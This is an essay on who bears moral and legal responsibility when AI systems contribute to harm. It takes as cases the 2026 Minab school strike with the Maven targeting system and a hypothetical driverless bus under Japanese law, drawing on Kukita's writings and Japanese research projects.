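On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Hindi daily Jagran (2026) reported that the United Nations had called the strike a war crime. Bloomberg's account of the causes relies on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, which has not been released. Erfan (2026) summarises what the officials said in a partisan newsletter, under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline simplifies their findings, because in Erfan's summary they also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, and the fault they found with AI was over-reliance on it.

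American forces were using Maven, a system that identifies possible targets by analysing data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports. Its maker, the company Palantir, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a September 2026 report in Outlook India. The following application of Kukita's arguments to Minab is not Kukita's own.

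Kukita's argument about reduced autonomy is more relevant to this case than Sparrow's. Sparrow's argument does not fit the case well because it concerns a weapon that chooses and attacks its targets by itself, whereas Maven supports people who order strikes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

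The average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, since many teams could have been working at once. But if the officers who approved the strike had only minutes and an old image, they had little chance to discover the mistake, and it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them. The leaders who set the pace and cut the staff do not have that excuse, and reducing the officers' blame does not reduce theirs unless Maven shaped those decisions too. Nyholm's questions also lead to these leaders, because they could have slowed the campaign or stopped using the system.

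Even if Palantir's denial is correct, the company may still share responsibility, because software can work as designed and still encourage bad decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This is very close to Kukita's worry about efficiency crowding out what is hard to measure. Palantir's engineers and the Pentagon both had a duty to consider that risk. It is not publicly known whether either neglected it.

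Distance may also have mattered, since an old image may not have shown that children were using the building. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a commander working from an old paper map could make the same mistake, so this part of the failure did not depend on AI.

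On Kiener's view, the analysts, officers, officials and engineers who contributed to the strike all owe the families an explanation, whether or not they were at fault. But nobody is required to make them give one. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or account publicly for what happened after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI creates a gap in accountability but not in blameworthiness. For the families in Minab, that accountability gap will remain at least until the Pentagon publishes its review.

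## Has Kukita proposed how Japanese law or policy should allocate responsibility?

There is no sign that Kukita has proposed such a rule. The closest thing to a policy document is the report Kukita submitted to the AI Network Society Promotion Council on 6 November 2017. Japan's communications ministry had formed the council in October 2016 to work on guidelines for AI developers and study the risks of networked AI. Kukita may have proposed a rule elsewhere, perhaps in the 2023 talk on automated driving accidents, but no text of such a rule has been found.

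### Advice to the communications ministry

Kukita wrote the report to tell the council what was happening around the world on AI, law and ethics. Most of its 28 pages list organisations and summarise more than 20 books. Kukita's own discussion of the ethics takes up the last four.

Kukita thought Japan was behind the United States and Europe. There, companies and governments were investing huge sums in AI, and governments, universities and NGOs had begun large efforts to deal with its dangers. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on safe AI, and DeepMind, a British AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had opened an ethics unit a month earlier. Japanese investment was growing but still below American levels, and the government led most of the discussion of safety. Kukita's list of Japanese efforts includes several research groups, but no NGO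 or company.

Kukita concluded that society needed ways to manage AI's risks and improve public understanding of it. Otherwise people might shun AI as dangerous, and society would lose its benefits. Kukita also concluded that Japan could learn from American and European efforts, and wanted to keep new technology from clashing too violently with laws, institutions and people's values.

This advice is about preparing for AI and leaves open who should pay or face punishment after an accident. The report contains no liability rule, compensation scheme, or division of fault between makers, owners and users. Kukita comes closest to allocating responsibility by claiming that we should not heavily blame people when machines have reduced their autonomy, but did not turn this claim into a rule that a court could apply.

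The most concrete policies in the report come from other people. Kukita describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when conflicts between trading programs made share prices fall 9% within minutes and temporarily wiped out more than a trillion dollars. Jerry Kaplan, who also proposed letting robots own property, suggested charging a small fee for each price request and delaying every trade by one second. Human traders would hardly notice the delay, but it would make high-speed trading much riskier. These measures would prevent harm without settling who is responsible for it, and Kukita does not say whether Japan should adopt them.

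### Later benefits and present victims

One argument in the report has clearer consequences for policy. Kukita questions the common claim that technology causes problems but benefits humanity in the long run, so it would be wrong to give up AI's future benefits because of its risks. Kukita asks whether the convenience we enjoy today compensates the people who suffered from diseases caused by industrial pollution. Kukita does not name a disease, but the best-known Japanese example is Minamata disease, which people got from eating fish contaminated with mercury from a chemical factory.

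Kukita accepts that we have a duty to let future generations live at least as well as we do, but does not think we have to suffer so that they can live more comfortably.

The argument is weaker when the benefits come soon. If driverless buses hit fewer people than human drivers do, delaying them also leads to deaths, and the people who would die are alive now. Kukita's reply explains why good overall results are no answer to the person a bus has hit, but it does not settle whether to introduce the buses. A natural conclusion, which Kukita does not draw, is that those who gain from a risky technology should compensate the people it injures.

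### The lethal "anywhere door"

In a 2021 lecture at Osaka University, "A new phase of the risk society", Kukita returned to the harms that societies accept. The sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "risk society" for a society that has come to take for granted the possibility of large disasters, such as financial crises or the destruction of nature. Kukita argued that AI could add to these disasters, because huge numbers of autonomous devices and programs connected in complicated networks might cause a catastrophe that nobody could predict. He added that less noticeable harms might be more dangerous, because they spread and become normal until people no longer react to them.

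Kukita used the example of the "anywhere door" from the manga *Doraemon*, which instantly takes people wherever they want to go. In Kukita's version, the door sometimes injures or kills its user, and sometimes hurts someone not involved in the journey. If everyone in Japan used it for daily travel, it would kill several thousand people a year and injure hundreds of thousands. Kukita asked whether society would accept such a door, and then showed Japan's road accident statistics for 2020.

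The comparison suggests that we accept road deaths partly out of habit, though it does not prove that we should give up cars. Most people would keep them, and many could give good reasons. But if we have stopped noticing how many people human drivers kill, being as safe as a human driver is a low standard for automated driving.

In the lecture, Kukita also warned that some people avoid responsibility for discriminatory decisions by saying that an AI made them, which is easier when nobody can understand why the system produced them. He said that anyone who calls a decision fair because an AI made it either is a swindler or does not understand AI. Matthias argues that the opacity of learning machines can leave nobody to blame, but Kukita's point is that it can also hide people who are to blame, such as someone who sells a carelessly built system. The slides do not propose any law to deal with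 this.

### If a driverless bus injures a pedestrian

Kukita does not say in any known text who should be responsible if, for example, a small driverless bus in a Japanese town fails to detect a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg. Japanese law partly answers this question for a bus operating at Level 4, which means that no human needs to drive or take over within set operating conditions.

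In April 2022 Japan's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow this kind of service. Takaaki Matsumiya (2022), a criminal law professor at Ritsumeikan University, described the new rules in a set of slides. The operator needs a permit and must appoint a supervisor, who either rides on board or monitors the bus remotely. The supervisor must watch whether the automated system is working and end the trip immediately if it is not. This monitoring does not legally count as driving, so the bus has no driver under the law.

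Matsumiya doubts that the supervisor's duty fits the usual definition of Level 4, under which nobody has to respond to requests from the system. In 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted a driver whose partly automated car had suddenly stopped detecting the vehicles ahead and accelerated into a collision. The court found that the driver should have stopped driving on becoming sleepy, about four minutes before the accident. Matsumiya argues that, by the same reasoning, a sleepy supervisor would have to stop the bus. In the town of Eiheiji, one person was already monitoring three vehicles remotely under an earlier Level 3 service, so one sleepy supervisor might have to stop all three.

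A research project led by Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, found in a psychological experiment that the better a machine performs, the more trouble people have managing its unintended risks. Inatani's final report attributes this to people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. The finding supports Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's doubt that people can stay alert for rare accidents. So the bus's supervisor, even if awake, may have a legal duty to intervene without meeting the control condition for moral blame.

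The pedestrian can be compensated without settling any of these questions. Nakagawa (中川由賀, 2019), a lawyer and professor at Chukyo University, explains that Japan's automobile liability law makes the person or firm that operates a vehicle for its own purposes liable almost regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance and a state compensation scheme support this system. According to 運輸政策研究 (2019), a transport policy journal, the government set up a study group under the law professor Seiichi Ochiai to consider whether the system would still work for automated vehicles. In March 2018 the group decided to keep the operator's liability at Levels 3 and 4, and to look for ways to help insurers recover their money from manufacturers. In our example, the bus company's insurer would pay the pedestrian first and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

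To recover the money under product liability law, the insurer has to show that the bus was defective. That is easy if a sensor was broken, but harder if the bus worked as designed and its software fails to recognise a small proportion of pedestrians. No software recognises everyone, so a court would have to decide what failure rate makes the bus defective. Sugawa (須川, 2022) argues in *自動運転を見越した法律と責任論の考察 1* ("Law and responsibility in anticipation of automated driving") that product liability law and many other current laws will no longer work at Levels 4 and 5.

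**Criminal negligence.** Criminal law still requires that somebody was at fault. Nakagawa expects that from Level 3 upwards, faulty systems will cause some accidents for which no driver can be criminally liable. At Level 4 there is no driver to charge. Prosecutors could consider the supervisor, and Matsumiya (2021) also lists carmakers, programmers, data suppliers and public authorities among those who might be responsible under civil or criminal law. But prosecutors would have to show that a particular person should have foreseen and prevented the accident. *AI・ロボットによる事故の責任の所在について* ("On responsibility for accidents caused by AI and robots"; Yamashita 山下, 2019) points out that an AI's "autonomous" decisions can lead to movements that humans cannot predict. The pedestrian may therefore receive full compensation although nobody is convicted or, perhaps, deserves to be.

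The case changes if the bus hit the pedestrian while swerving to avoid five other people. Japanese criminal law does not punish someone who causes harm to avert an immediate danger, if there was no other way and the harm is no greater than the harm averted. Lawyers disagree about whether such an act is lawful or merely excusable. Matsumiya argues that programmers cannot rely on an excuse, because the law excuses people for human weakness in an emergency and programmers make their choices calmly in advance. It is also unclear whether saving more people justifies the choice. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane and kill its passengers to save people on the ground.

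Matsumiya cites a 1914 Japanese ruling that someone who lawfully harms a third party while escaping a natural disaster must still pay for the damage. For automated driving, Matsumiya suggests insurance that does not depend on anyone's negligence, with those who profit from the technology liable in proportion to their gains. Kukita's pollution argument supports this kind of rule, since the five people's survival does not compensate the one with the broken leg.

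In January 2024 a working group at Japan's Digital Agency was considering how to regulate self-driving cars, and Inatani (2024) submitted an opinion on its plans. Inatani questioned whether the concepts of negligence and defect suit AI systems, which behave probabilistically and can cause trouble through interactions between their parts. He wanted civil liability to give whoever can manage a risk a reason to keep managing it. In May 2025 parliament passed a general AI law to promote research and the use of AI, but it includes no penalties and no rules on compensating accident victims.

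### Three publicly funded projects

Researchers funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency have gone further than Kukita towards a legal proposal. Kukita mentioned the funding programme, which began in 2016, in a 2017 report, but is not listed as a member or collaborator of the three projects on responsibility that it supported. The only documented link is an article Kukita wrote for a special issue of the Robotics Society of Japan's journal in January 2020. One of the projects organised the issue, with contributors from inside and outside its team.

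Kazuya Matsuura, a philosopher at Toyo University, led a project on the concept of responsibility from 2017 to 2021. Matsuura analyses responsibility as a relation with four parts, in which somebody owes something to somebody else because of something that happened. For example, a company may owe damages to the victims of its pollution. Whoever owes something must be able to provide it, so a doctor cannot be responsible for bringing a dead patient back to life. Matsuura leaves open whether a machine could owe something to somebody.

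Like Kukita, Matsuura thinks the modern idea of a free individual fits badly with what people and machines do together. Matsuura suggests looking at the character or tendencies of whatever caused an accident instead of searching for one person's free choice. Machines and companies have tendencies too, so we could criticise a bus company for habitually ignoring warnings even if no employee chose to hurt anyone. Matsuura admits that this would be hard to put into practice, and that the project had achieved almost nothing towards its aim of providing a basis for legislation.

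The roboticist Minoru Asada, of Osaka University, led a project over the same period on whether AI systems should have legal personhood. Asada's final report concludes that there is little need for it at present. Existing company law can handle payments, and owners might use a robot's separate legal status to escape their own liability. Another danger is that the law, which now treats everyone who is born as a person, might begin to require some special quality and exclude people who lack it.

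Asada's team also surveyed the public about fictional robot accidents. People held the robot less responsible than its user or maker, and they were more inclined to want the maker to apologize and explain than to be punished. The project suggested extending strict liability, which does not require fault, and using agreements in which prosecutors postpone charges against a company.

Inatani led the legal work in Asada's project and then ran the third project, on distributing legal responsibility, from 2020 to 2023. Inatani says it is unrealistic to order users to resist influences they are not aware of, or to order designers to predict every effect their machine will have on users. This reasoning resembles Kukita's argument about reduced autonomy. In an online survey carried out with British researchers, Japanese respondents assigned more blame overall for self-driving car accidents than British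 respondents did, and linked the accidents to less obvious causes. Inatani's team warned that hindsight could lead people in Japan to blame those responsible too severely.

Inatani advocates "agile governance", in which government and companies keep revising the rules as they learn about new risks. In *Can Our Society Forgive a “Mistake” of Autonomous Systems?*, he extends this approach to criminal justice. The Digital Agency has adopted agile governance as one of its principles.

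Agile governance could make buses safer more quickly, because a company that does not fear prosecution has less reason to hide a fault. But companies will learn some lessons from accidents that injure people, and Kukita's pollution argument applies to those people, because safer buses in 2030 do not compensate someone hurt in 2026. Strict liability would cover the pedestrian's treatment. Whether the pedestrian also gets an explanation depends on the terms of the agreement, since a company could disclose everything about the accident to prosecutors alone.
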